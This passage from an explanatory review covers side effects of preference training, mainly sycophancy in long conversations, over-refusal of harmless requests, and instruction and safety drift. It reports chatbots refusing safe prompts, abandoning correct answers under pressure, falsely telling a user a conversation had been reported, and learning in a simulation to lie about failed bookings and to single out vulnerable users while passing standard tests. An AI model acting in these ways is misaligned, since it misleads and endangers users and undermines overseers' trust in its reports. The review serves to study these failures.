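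RLVR, which does not rely on human preferences, can also reduce variety. Wang and colleagues found that entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, fell quickly to about 0.1 during ordinary RLVR on mathematics. It stayed near 0.3 with ICPO, their method of rewarding restraint. Four general methods for maintaining variety raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on problems given in pieces by 0.5 to 4.4 points over ordinary RLVR, compared with 8.2 points for ICPO. Variety may help a model drop a bad early assumption, but it does not seem to account for all of ICPO's gain.

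An evaluator can test for sameness by drawing many replies to one request and measuring how much they differ in wording and content. In a conversational version of this test, the user would reject one suggestion after another and ask for something different each time. A chatbot with too little variety would offer the same idea in new words. The research on typicality bias included simulated dialogue, but its explanation of the bias is based on ratings of single replies.

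### Lost skills

Training a model to please raters can make it worse at tasks the raters never judged. The InstructGPT paper calls this the alignment tax. After PPO, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing the original training task, text prediction, into the PPO updates reduced these losses more than a stronger KL penalty did. Performance on some tests recovered fully, but the model still fell short of GPT-3 on reading comprehension and translation.

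The loss in accuracy seems to shrink as models grow. In Anthropic's 2022 experiments, RLHF hurt small models on standard tests, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better. A year later, OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after RLHF. Post-training greatly improved its score on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Exam answers depend mostly on knowledge from pretraining, so these results don't rule out losses in other skills, and GPT-4's calibration did get worse.

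Another remedy is to average a model's weights from before and after RLHF. Lin and colleagues compared this with several other methods in 2023 and found that it gave the best balance between keeping old skills and gaining reward. Current recipes also mix many kinds of training, including RLVR on mathematics and code, so a developer can add practice for a skill that starts to decline. This mixing makes losses easier to manage, but makes it hard to tell how much of any remaining loss comes from RLHF.

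To detect losses, a tester has to run the same broad set of tests before and after each stage of training, including tests of skills the stage was not meant to change. The InstructGPT and GPT-4 comparisons used single prompts. Almost no one has checked whether RLHF on single replies weakens skills that appear only in conversation, such as using a detail from ten turns earlier.

### Refusing harmless requests

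A refusal is nearly always safe, so a reward for harmlessness can teach a model to refuse too often. Suppose a good answer scores 1 for helpfulness but loses 20 if the safety model flags it, and a refusal scores 0. If the safety model wrongly flags 10% of good answers on some topic, answering scores 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1 on average, so refusing scores higher. This most affects harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because the safety model is most likely to misjudge those.

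An early version of GPT-4 refused to help a user who asked where to find cheap cigarettes. OpenAI partly blamed gaps in its instructions to raters. Its remedy was a set of classifiers, each a copy of GPT-4 with a written rubric. For one rubric, the classifier sorted a reply into four types:

- a refusal in the desired style
- a refusal in the wrong style, such as an evasive one
- a reply with forbidden content
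- a safe reply that does not refuse

The policy earned an extra reward for properly refusing harmful requests and for answering requests that were certain to be harmless. The final version of GPT-4 noted the health risks of smoking and then suggested shops with discounts on cigarettes. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 answered 82% fewer forbidden requests than GPT-3.5. That figure reflects all the changes between the two models and does not measure how often GPT-4 still refused harmless requests.

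Measuring false refusals takes a separate set of prompts. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, has 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 similar prompts that are unsafe. A test needs both kinds because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones. With its default instructions, Llama 2 refused 38% of the safe prompts outright.

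Developers have since moved away from all-or-nothing refusals. With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI began judging the safety of the reply instead of the request during training, and rewarding the most helpful reply within safe limits. A model trained this way might answer a question about fireworks by explaining the chemistry without giving a recipe. This removes some of the conflict between helpfulness and safety, because a partial answer can score well on both.

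These tests, too, consist of single requests. A conversation can make false refusals more or less likely. If a user has already explained that they are a nurse, a question about lethal doses is easier to answer. But one alarming word early on may make a chatbot more likely to refuse harmless requests later. To measure this, a tester could ask the same harmless question at the start of a chat and again after several turns on a sensitive subject, then compare the refusal rates.

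## Agreement and flattery over many turns

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or good for them. A chatbot may praise a weak poem because the user wrote it, drop a correct answer because the user objects, or encourage a harmful plan. Researchers have tested sycophancy in conversations of up to 25 exchanges, but they have measured most other drawbacks of RLHF only in single replies.

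### Why raters reward agreement

Perez, Ringer and colleagues at Anthropic published the first large study of models agreeing with users in 2022, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. Simulated users gave introductions that revealed their views on politics, philosophy or language research, then asked a multiple-choice question on the subject. On philosophy and language research, more than 90% of the largest models' answers matched the user's view. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that the large pretrained models already agreed with users before RLHF, which neither increased nor removed the tendency.

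Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, moved from opinions to tasks with better and worse answers. They tested five assistants of the time, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, in four ways:

- Feedback: the assistants judged arguments, poems and mathematical solutions more favourably if the user claimed to like them or to have written them, and less favourably if the user disliked them.
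- Doubt: when a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised for correct answers and sometimes replaced them with wrong ones. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
- Suggested answers: a wrong suggestion from a user who was "really not sure" cut accuracy by up to 27%.
- Copied mistakes: when users credited famous poems to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, even though they could name the right poet when asked.

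Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause by having GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data using 23 features, such as whether a reply was truthful or matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model built on these features predicted which reply people preferred 71.3% of the time, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points, but with a weak KL penalty, training can turn even a small preference into a strong tendency in the model.

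In another experiment, a simulated user stated one of 266 common misconceptions. Sharma and colleagues generated 4,096 replies that agreed with it and used a reward model to pick the most convincing. The reward model behind Claude 2 preferred this reply to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the error, but chose the false reply 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers without internet access also favoured explained corrections less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

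Yet optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Choosing the reply it scored highest out of up to 32 made the assistant less likely to follow a user's wrong suggestion or copy a mistake. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, biased feedback and copied mistakes both increased. Some sycophancy was present before that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed.

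### When training strengthens it

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when each outcome should occur. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let p be the share of the starting model's replies that agree with it. Under the ideal policy, that share changes by

p(1 − p)(m_agree − m_correct) / Z

Here m_agree is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing replies, m_correct is the same average over the replies that correct the user, and Z is the average over all replies. Training makes agreement more common exactly when m_agree is larger than m_correct. If the model almost never agrees with the false belief, p(1 − p) is close to zero and training has little to amplify.

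Because training weights replies exponentially by score, a few agreeing replies with very high scores can outweigh many with low ones. Suppose the model agrees 20% of the time and every correction scores 1. Nine in ten agreeing replies score 0, but the tenth is charming enough to score 3. Agreeing replies score lower on average, and light training with β at 2 reduces their share to 17%. With β at 0.5, their share rises to 58%, and nearly all of them are the charming kind. A developer who checked only the average scores, or stopped training early, would miss the problem.

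Shapira and colleagues then measured how often public reward models score agreement above correction. For each question in which the user was mistaken, they generated and scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. This may explain the mixed results for Claude 2, because the overall effect depends on which questions the training includes.

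They also suggest, without testing it, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who writes a prompt also judges the replies. Someone who holds a false belief may prefer a reply that supports it. Anthropic collected its early conversations this way, with the advantage that workers knew what they were asking for. This arrangement could therefore help a reward model learn what users mean but make it worse at judging whether they are right.

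Training before the preference stage also affects how readily a model agrees with people. Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from base models to finished chatbots, on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt already contained someone's claim about the answer, every base model leaned towards it, and more so if it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But when a user merely objected to an answer the model had given, base models mostly kept it. Every later version dropped its answer more often than its base model did, including those that had only had supervised fine-tuning.

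Distinguishing these two behaviours helps reconcile the earlier findings. Perez and colleagues put the user's view in the prompt, and base models already defer to views stated there. Models mostly start giving way in conversation after pretraining, so the post-training data are a natural place to look for a remedy. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) reports a compatible result. Across 741 saved versions of models in 30 families of training runs, a base model's behaviour predicted little about which questions the finished chatbot would give way on.

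### Repeated objections

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) puts chatbots under more pressure than a single "Are you sure?" A language model plays a user who firmly believes something false and makes a new argument after every reply, for up to 25 exchanges. The model picks each argument from a list of 24 tactics, such as appeals to authority or pity. A judge model rates how firmly the chatbot holds the correct position, from 4 down to 0. The conversation ends at 0, which means the chatbot has asserted the false belief as a general truth.

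Half of the 200 test questions contain a false factual assumption, and half rest on a stereotype. The table shows the share of conversations in which each chatbot had collapsed by a given exchange.

| | Facts: by 5 | Facts: by 10 | Facts: by 25 | Stereotypes: by 5 | Stereotypes: by 10 | Stereotypes: by 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% | 41% | 54% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% | 30% | 46% | 55% |
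| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% | 9% | 15% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% | 0% | 10% | 20% |

The factual results include the 2% to 8% of conversations in which the chatbot was wrong from the start. Tang and colleagues suggest that chatbots resist stereotypes better because developers specifically train them not to endorse stereotypes. Some chatbots still advised users to act on a stereotype without ever saying it was true, and the collapse rate does not count these replies.

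A five-exchange test misses many failures. The table's figures are cumulative, so they can only rise, and the rise does not show that chatbots become more likely to give in as a conversation goes on. On factual questions, Claude gave in during the next five exchanges in 34% of the conversations where it was still holding its position after 5, but in only 7% of those where it was still holding it after 15. The questions that remain by then are probably the ones on which Claude is hardest to persuade.

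How the user applies pressure makes a large difference to how often a chatbot gives in. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) had tested five-exchange conversations with objections written in advance. With those scripts, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in on 20% of the factual questions by the fifth exchange, compared with 50% when the user responded to what it wrote. Claude Sonnet 5 was the responsive user, the judge and one of the chatbots tested, which may have helped or hurt its own results. A person who checked 100 of the judge's verdicts agreed with 88.

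Some chatbots also produce visible reasoning before they reply. In 50% to 89% of the collapses that Tang and colleagues could examine, this reasoning still contained the correct position. In one conversation, a user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek's reasoning on the twelfth exchange described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply agreed with the user and contained no correction. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model chooses to please the user. The evidence rules out simple ignorance in these cases, but visible reasoning does not always reliably show how a model arrived at its reply.

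It is less clear which arguments work best. The judge's rating fell after 44% of emotional appeals but only 20% of appeals to logic. But the simulated user chose when to use each tactic, so emotional appeals may have come when the chatbot was already starting to give way. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) reports that the tactic explained almost none of the variation among eight models. The models gave way to plain repetition 15% of the time, and slightly less often to emotional appeals. Their responses depended more on how hard the user's claim was to check. They almost always held on to well-known facts, but gave way more on puzzles that took more steps to solve.

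Few real users argue for 25 exchanges. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tests shorter conversations, in which a simulated user sends five messages about an everyday matter and presses for a preferred answer. In one scenario, a user who is nervous about a performance review wants help justifying manipulated test data. The eight models tested included newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. With basic instructions, failure rates ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In 94% of the failures, the sycophantic passage the judge cited came after the first reply. These failure rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the team built two versions of each scenario and kept the one that made another model fail.

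### Justified changes of mind

A model can be justified in changing its answer even when the user supplies no new fact. An objection is itself evidence if users object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Suppose they object to 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. An objection then divides the odds that the answer is right by six. A model that was 90% sure should drop to 60% and keep its answer, while one that was 70% sure should drop to 28% and change it. Repeating the objection adds almost no evidence, because a user who has objected once will probably object again whether the answer is right or wrong.

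The models that Yao and colleagues tested did not follow this pattern. When the user named another answer, most of the post-trained models gave up firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones. To see this, the team had to separate how firmly a model held its answer from how far the user moved it:

lead = ln(P(own answer) / P(user's answer))

push = lead before the user's claim − lead after it

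The model switches to the user's answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. A push of 1 is enough if the model started at 60% to 40% (a lead of 0.41), but not if it started at 90% to 10% (a lead of 2.2). A model may therefore rarely change its answers because it started out very confident, which is common after post-training, rather than because it gives less weight to the user's opinion.

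Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, show that a single score can hide differences in how models respond to different kinds of objection. They replayed conversations with eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about 760,000 times, with and without an objection, to subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion than with no objection, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer without offering an opinion. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with increases of 13 points for the opinion and 22 for the dispute. Across ten of the models, the rankings under the two kinds of objection were almost unrelated. On arithmetic, one model reworked the problem under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned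 correct answers without showing any new work.

FIGS has separate rules for resisting mere insistence and for accepting new evidence. Its judge found no violation of the second rule in any of 16 runs, which is reassuring but also means that those scenarios were too easy to tell the models apart. Human judges do not fully agree on how sycophantic a conversation is. Their agreement was 0.60, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) add in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy has generally not examined how people perceive the replies labelled sycophantic.

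### What a chatbot knows about its user

Chatbots increasingly carry information from one conversation to the next, which gives them more to agree with. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) asked 38 American students to use a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks. Each student sent an average of 90 messages in one continuous conversation. The team then gave five models requests for personal advice, with and without this history, and had another model judge whether the replies were overly agreeable. They also tested the models with only a memory profile, a short summary of what the history revealed about the user.

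| Significant change in agreement sycophancy | Cause |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: +45% | Memory profile |
| Claude Sonnet 4: +33% | Memory profile |
| GPT-4.1 Mini: +16% | Memory profile |
| Llama 4 Scout: +25% | Conversation history |
| GPT-5.1: none | – |

For the first three models, a short profile had a larger effect than the full conversation, so length alone cannot explain the increase. Length or the presence of any conversation may still contribute, since artificial conversations unrelated to the user also raised the figure, by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini. The result for GPT-5.1 suggests that the effect is avoidable, though the study does not show what OpenAI did differently.

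Jain and colleagues also asked the participants to rate explanations of political topics. The explanations reflected a participant's own views more strongly only when the model could infer those views. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred them at least fairly accurately for 71% of participants, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. Some people may want explanations that reflect their views, so whether this is sycophancy or useful personalisation depends partly on values.

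The study compared new replies to the same requests, so it did not track how agreement builds up within a conversation. Huang and Zhang's replays suggest how that might happen. They inserted into the conversation history a moral verdict that the model would rarely give on its own, then asked again without any pressure. The models returned to their usual verdict only about half as often as when they answered afresh, and about 40% as often if the inserted verdict came with reasons. A chatbot that has agreed with a user at length is therefore likely to do so again, much as chatbots stick to early guesses when a request arrives in pieces.

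### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a real product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing a new version of GPT-4o. GPT-4o was then the standard model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used every week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

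OpenAI first blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that ChatGPT's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed how the model used memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

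Adding a new reward signal can make a model favor flattery even if the old signal stays the same. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and ratings have 10%, the candid reply scores higher overall, 0.77 to 0.63. If the split is 60% to 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. OpenAI has not published the weights it gave these signals, and it described its explanation as an early assessment, so it is uncertain how much users' ratings contributed to the problem.

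Before release, OpenAI's offline tests of the update, which ran it on fixed sets of prompts, looked good, but none of the offline tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Safety tests concentrated on harm caused by malicious users. In A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small group given the new version with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. This was weak evidence of quality, because the A/B tests relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the model had just been trained to improve. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

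OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as grounds to stop one, even if the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results were good. It would also give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight in the feedback it used for training. Neither account includes results from these commitments.

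The problem continued after OpenAI restored the old version. In May 2025, ChatGPT spent almost a month encouraging a user named Allan Brooks to believe that the fate of the world depended on him. It told him that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet, encouraged him to build a tractor beam and urged him to warn the American government. Steven Adler obtained the transcripts from Brooks and analysed more than a million words of them in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). According to Adler, when he ran OpenAI's own safety tools on the transcripts, they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages.

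Once Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It told him that it had done so and that people would review the case, but OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no way to do this. The false claim was another reply that told Brooks what he wanted to hear. A single case cannot show how common such conversations are or what part of training caused this one, but it does show how far agreement can go when each reply builds on a month of earlier ones, which a test with five exchanges would not have reproduced.

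### Learning which users to mislead

A reward based on users' own ratings has a further risk, because the model can learn to treat different users differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated this with Llama 3 8B and several other models. Language models played the users and rated the replies, and the team repeatedly trained the chatbot on its best- and worst-rated conversations. Four kinds of conversation produced four kinds of bad behaviour:

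- When users wanted support for a harmful habit, the chatbot learned to encourage it.
- When a booking failed out of the user's sight, it learned to claim that the booking had worked.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the risks.
- When users asked political questions, it learned to agree with even extreme views.

In the conversations about harmful habits, Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users respond well to encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from what it had been told about their character and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This earns the most reward, because encouraging all users would lose the approval of the other 98%. It is also hard to detect. A random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of the vulnerable users, and the chatbot scored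 no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Obvious safeguards worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety data improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when that data made up 75% of the training examples. Having GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some cases. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

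The simulated users gave these ratings because the researchers told them how to react, so the experiment does not show how many real people would reward such behaviour. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. Attempts to train over as many as ten steps were unstable and produced no more harm than training on the short conversations. The experiment does show that an average across users can look good while a small group receives dangerous advice. Paid raters are a safer source of rewards in this respect, because the chatbot usually knows nothing about the person who will judge it.

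### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to improve raters' judgements. Sharma and colleagues recommend combining several people's judgements and helping raters check facts. Their experiment suggests that this is necessary, since unaided crowdworkers became less reliable as misconceptions got harder. However, they did not train a model on improved judgements. Cleaning the existing data may not be enough. Pulipaka and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which models became sycophantic even after training on carefully filtered examples.

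More evidence supports a separate reward for honesty. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation that Claude 2's reward model scored. Choosing replies by these scores gave more truthful results than using the original reward model, though there was still much room for improvement. On the hardest misconceptions, when the original reward model picked the best of 4,096 replies from a model instructed to be sycophantic, the chosen reply was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect judge of truth would have reduced this only to about 25%, because for some misconceptions none of the replies was truthful.

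Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty on agreement with false beliefs that stops training from making it more common:

penalty = β · ln(m_agree / m_correct), or zero if this is negative

In the earlier example with β at 0.5, subtracting 0.86 from the score of every agreeing reply would bring their share back from 58% to 20%. The researchers did not train a model this way, but they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a program chose the best of several replies. The method needs a detector for replies that endorse a false belief. If the detector misses subtle agreement, the policy can learn to agree subtly, which is another case of over-optimisation.

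Synthetic training data can teach a model that a claim's truth does not depend on the user's opinion. In 2023, Wei and colleagues at Google fine-tuned models on simple claims paired with user opinions unrelated to whether the claims were true. The models then agreed with users less often on new prompts, and their general abilities did not suffer. The experiment used single prompts, so it did not test whether such training would still work when a user keeps arguing.

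Rewarding long-term benefit would address the short-term focus that OpenAI blamed, and could account for harms that a thumbs-up misses. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* cites controlled trials in which sycophantic replies made people more dependent on the chatbot and less inclined to act considerately towards others. But later ratings are not always better. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, users who took the harmful action enjoyed it at first and then rated the chatbot more highly, so the delayed feedback rewarded bad advice. A useful measure would have to be taken late enough for the harm to appear, and record more than satisfaction.

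Instructions are the quickest remedy to test, and they work better than one might expect. Pulipaka and colleagues gave chatbots basic instructions, instructions to put accuracy first, or instructions to be both accurate and proportionately warm. They also measured coldness, defined as ignoring or misrepresenting what users shared about their situation.

| Share of conversations that failed | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophancy | Gemini 3.8 Flash: coldness | GPT-6 Astra: sycophancy | GPT-6 Astra: coldness |
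|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

A test of sycophancy alone would rank the accuracy-first instructions highest and miss that they serve upset users less well. The balanced instructions avoided most of that problem, but Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned them to the benchmark's rules, so they may do less well elsewhere. The team also warns developers not to use the benchmark's judge as a reward, because a chatbot would learn to score well on the rules as the judge applies them instead of becoming more honest or more considerate.

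## Instructions and safety rules that weaken as a conversation grows

An instruction to put accuracy first helps only while the model keeps following it. Late in a chat, a model may stop following an instruction a developer or user gave at the start, such as "Always reply in French". It may also lose behaviour it learned in training, such as directing a suicidal user to a crisis line.

The difference between written instructions and trained behaviour affects how each is tested and repaired. A program can repeat a written instruction word for word and can often check whether the chatbot followed it. Trained behaviour depends on the model's weights, which do not change during a chat. If that behaviour has weakened by turn 50, the conversation has become one in which training no longer produces the intended reply.

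### Measuring instruction drift

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, with each copy sending one message per round. One copy played the user and the other played the assistant being tested. Each had its own system prompt, the opening text in which a developer describes how a chatbot should behave.

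To measure obedience at a given round, the program went back to it, replaced the user's message with a test question and had the assistant answer. If the system prompt was "Always reply in French", the question might be what to do in London as a tourist, and language-detection software scored the answer. Each of the 100 system prompts had its own program that scored answers from 0 to 1, so the test needed no human or AI judge. The prompts covered languages, answer formats, multiple-choice replies, characters to play and facts to remember.

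Li and colleagues had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, one of them playing the user, and gave each copy a randomly chosen system prompt. In 200 conversations, Llama 2-Chat 70B, the model for which Meta had developed Ghost Attention, followed its own prompt less and less as the conversations went on. GPT-3.5 did better, but its score still fell by 10%. Llama 2-Chat also began to follow the other copy's prompt, which it could only have picked up from that copy's messages. Li and colleagues ran a control in which the simulated user had no system prompt, and concluded that the competing prompt had not caused the drift.

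### Why an early instruction loses force

A language model chooses each token by weighing all the earlier ones, a mechanism called attention. The weights add up to 1, so if the model spread them evenly, a 100-token system prompt would get half the attention after 100 more tokens of conversation and 5% after 1,900.

Li and colleagues tracked the system prompt's share of attention in one small part of Llama 2 7B over 12 conversations. The share stayed almost constant while the model was writing a reply and dropped sharply between turns. If attention were spread evenly, the share would have fallen smoothly as the text grew, so the other speaker's text seems to matter more than length alone.

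The researchers then built a method that increases the model's attention to the system prompt. It raises the prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, with k between 0 and 1, and reduces the rest to fit. With k at 0.5, a share of 0.1 becomes 0.32. The model followed its instructions better, as we would expect if declining attention had weakened them. But more attention to an instruction might help the model follow it even if something else had weakened it, so the result is only modest support for the attention explanation.

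A second possible cause is the preference data. Conversations in Anthropic's and Meta's early datasets were short on average, so RLHF gave those models little practice following instructions from many turns earlier. Li and colleagues attribute drift to the mismatch between such training and open-ended dialogue, but they did not test this by training on longer conversations. They did find that the chat version of Llama 2 7B paid more attention to the system prompt than the base version, and concluded that RLHF reduces drift but does not eliminate it. However, they did not measure whether the models followed the prompt in that comparison, and the chat version had also had supervised fine-tuning, which may explain some of the difference.

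The conversation's style may be a third cause. Pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the same style, so twenty casual replies make another casual reply more likely, even if the first message asked for formality. This would explain why Llama 2-Chat picked up its partner's instruction. Models similarly build on their own early guesses, which makes them less accurate when a request arrives in pieces.

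### Does drift keep growing?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift levels off. They measured how much a model's token probabilities differed from those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference because it kept to its instructions well. In one test, models had to rewrite a passage as three bullet points in an academic tone while a user pushed for an increasingly informal style over eight turns. In another, models played customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, in simulated conversations with a service agent.

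In both tests the distance from GPT-4.1 moved up and down around a level that differed between models, with no steady growth. Dongre and colleagues estimated this level by fitting

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b · D(t) + noise

Here D(t) is the distance at turn t. The expected change is zero when D equals −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B in the rewriting test, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, which gives a distance of 20.4.

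Dongre and colleagues interpret a negative b as a force that pulls the model back towards this level. However, values that vary randomly around a fixed average would also give a b of about −1, because a lower value tends to follow an unusually high one. The fit is therefore evidence that drift did not build up, but not that anything corrected it. Eight turns also give only seven changes to fit.

Reminders usually helped. In the customer test, restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced the average distance by 6% to 12%. A judge model's ratings of how well the replies suited the customer's goal and character rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4. In the rewriting test, reminders lowered the estimated level for Llama 3.1 8B from 20.4 to 17.6 but raised it slightly for the 70B version, from 14.8 to 15.7.

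Obedience can stabilize at a poor level. A chatbot told to answer in French that switches to English at turn 3 and stays in English has stopped drifting, but it is still breaking its instruction. These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, since obedience could fall over the first few rounds and then settle. Neither experiment covers the hundreds of messages that some real conversations contain.

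### Leaving the assistant character

Trained behaviour is harder to track because no single instruction defines it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing text, as it answered questions in its normal character and in up to 275 others, such as an editor, a ghost or an oracle. They subtracted the average activations for the other characters from the average for the normal one, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis measures how closely its current activations resemble those of its usual assistant character.

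Other AI models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant end in coding and writing conversations but moved much further from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened with all three models, whichever of three AI systems played the user.

Length alone cannot explain this, because coding conversations could be just as long. The content of the latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The model's position therefore depended mostly on what the user had just written. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept it near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and pressure to reflect on its own nature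 moved it away. A long conversation can still do harm by gradually leading users to make such disclosures or press the model about its nature.

In a separate two-turn test, models that moved further from the assistant end in their first reply more often gave a harmful second reply, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Replies near the assistant end were very rarely harmful, but some characters far from it were harmless too.

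Lu and colleagues also tested a way to hold a model in place, called activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis and τ is the lowest position allowed along it. If v has length 1 and τ is 5, a position of 3 moves up to 5, and a position of 7 stays at 7. On 1,100 prompts designed to draw harmful replies, capping activations at several layers reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

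The evidence from long conversations consists of a few case studies. In one from Anthropic's summary of the research, Llama 3.3 70B gradually took on the role of romantic companion to a simulated user in distress and responded enthusiastically when the user hinted at self-harm. With capping, it did not respond this way to the same user messages. Such cases show that the failure can occur without anyone trying to cause it, but they don't show how often it does. The three models are also older than today's leading chatbots.

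### OpenAI's warning about long conversations

On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. OpenAI later denied this. On the day of the lawsuit, the company published *Helping people when they need it most*, which refers to "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming any.

In that statement, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a crisis line when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that broke its safety rules. The statement gives no failure rate or cause. Still, OpenAI can observe far more real conversations than outside researchers can, and it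 had little reason to invent this weakness.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that replies fell short of the company's guidelines 65% to 80% less often across several areas of mental health. Three kinds of measurement lie behind the report:

| Area | Fall in unwanted replies in real use | Fall in unwanted replies according to clinicians | Automated test, August GPT-5 | Automated test, October GPT-5 |
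|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% | 91% |
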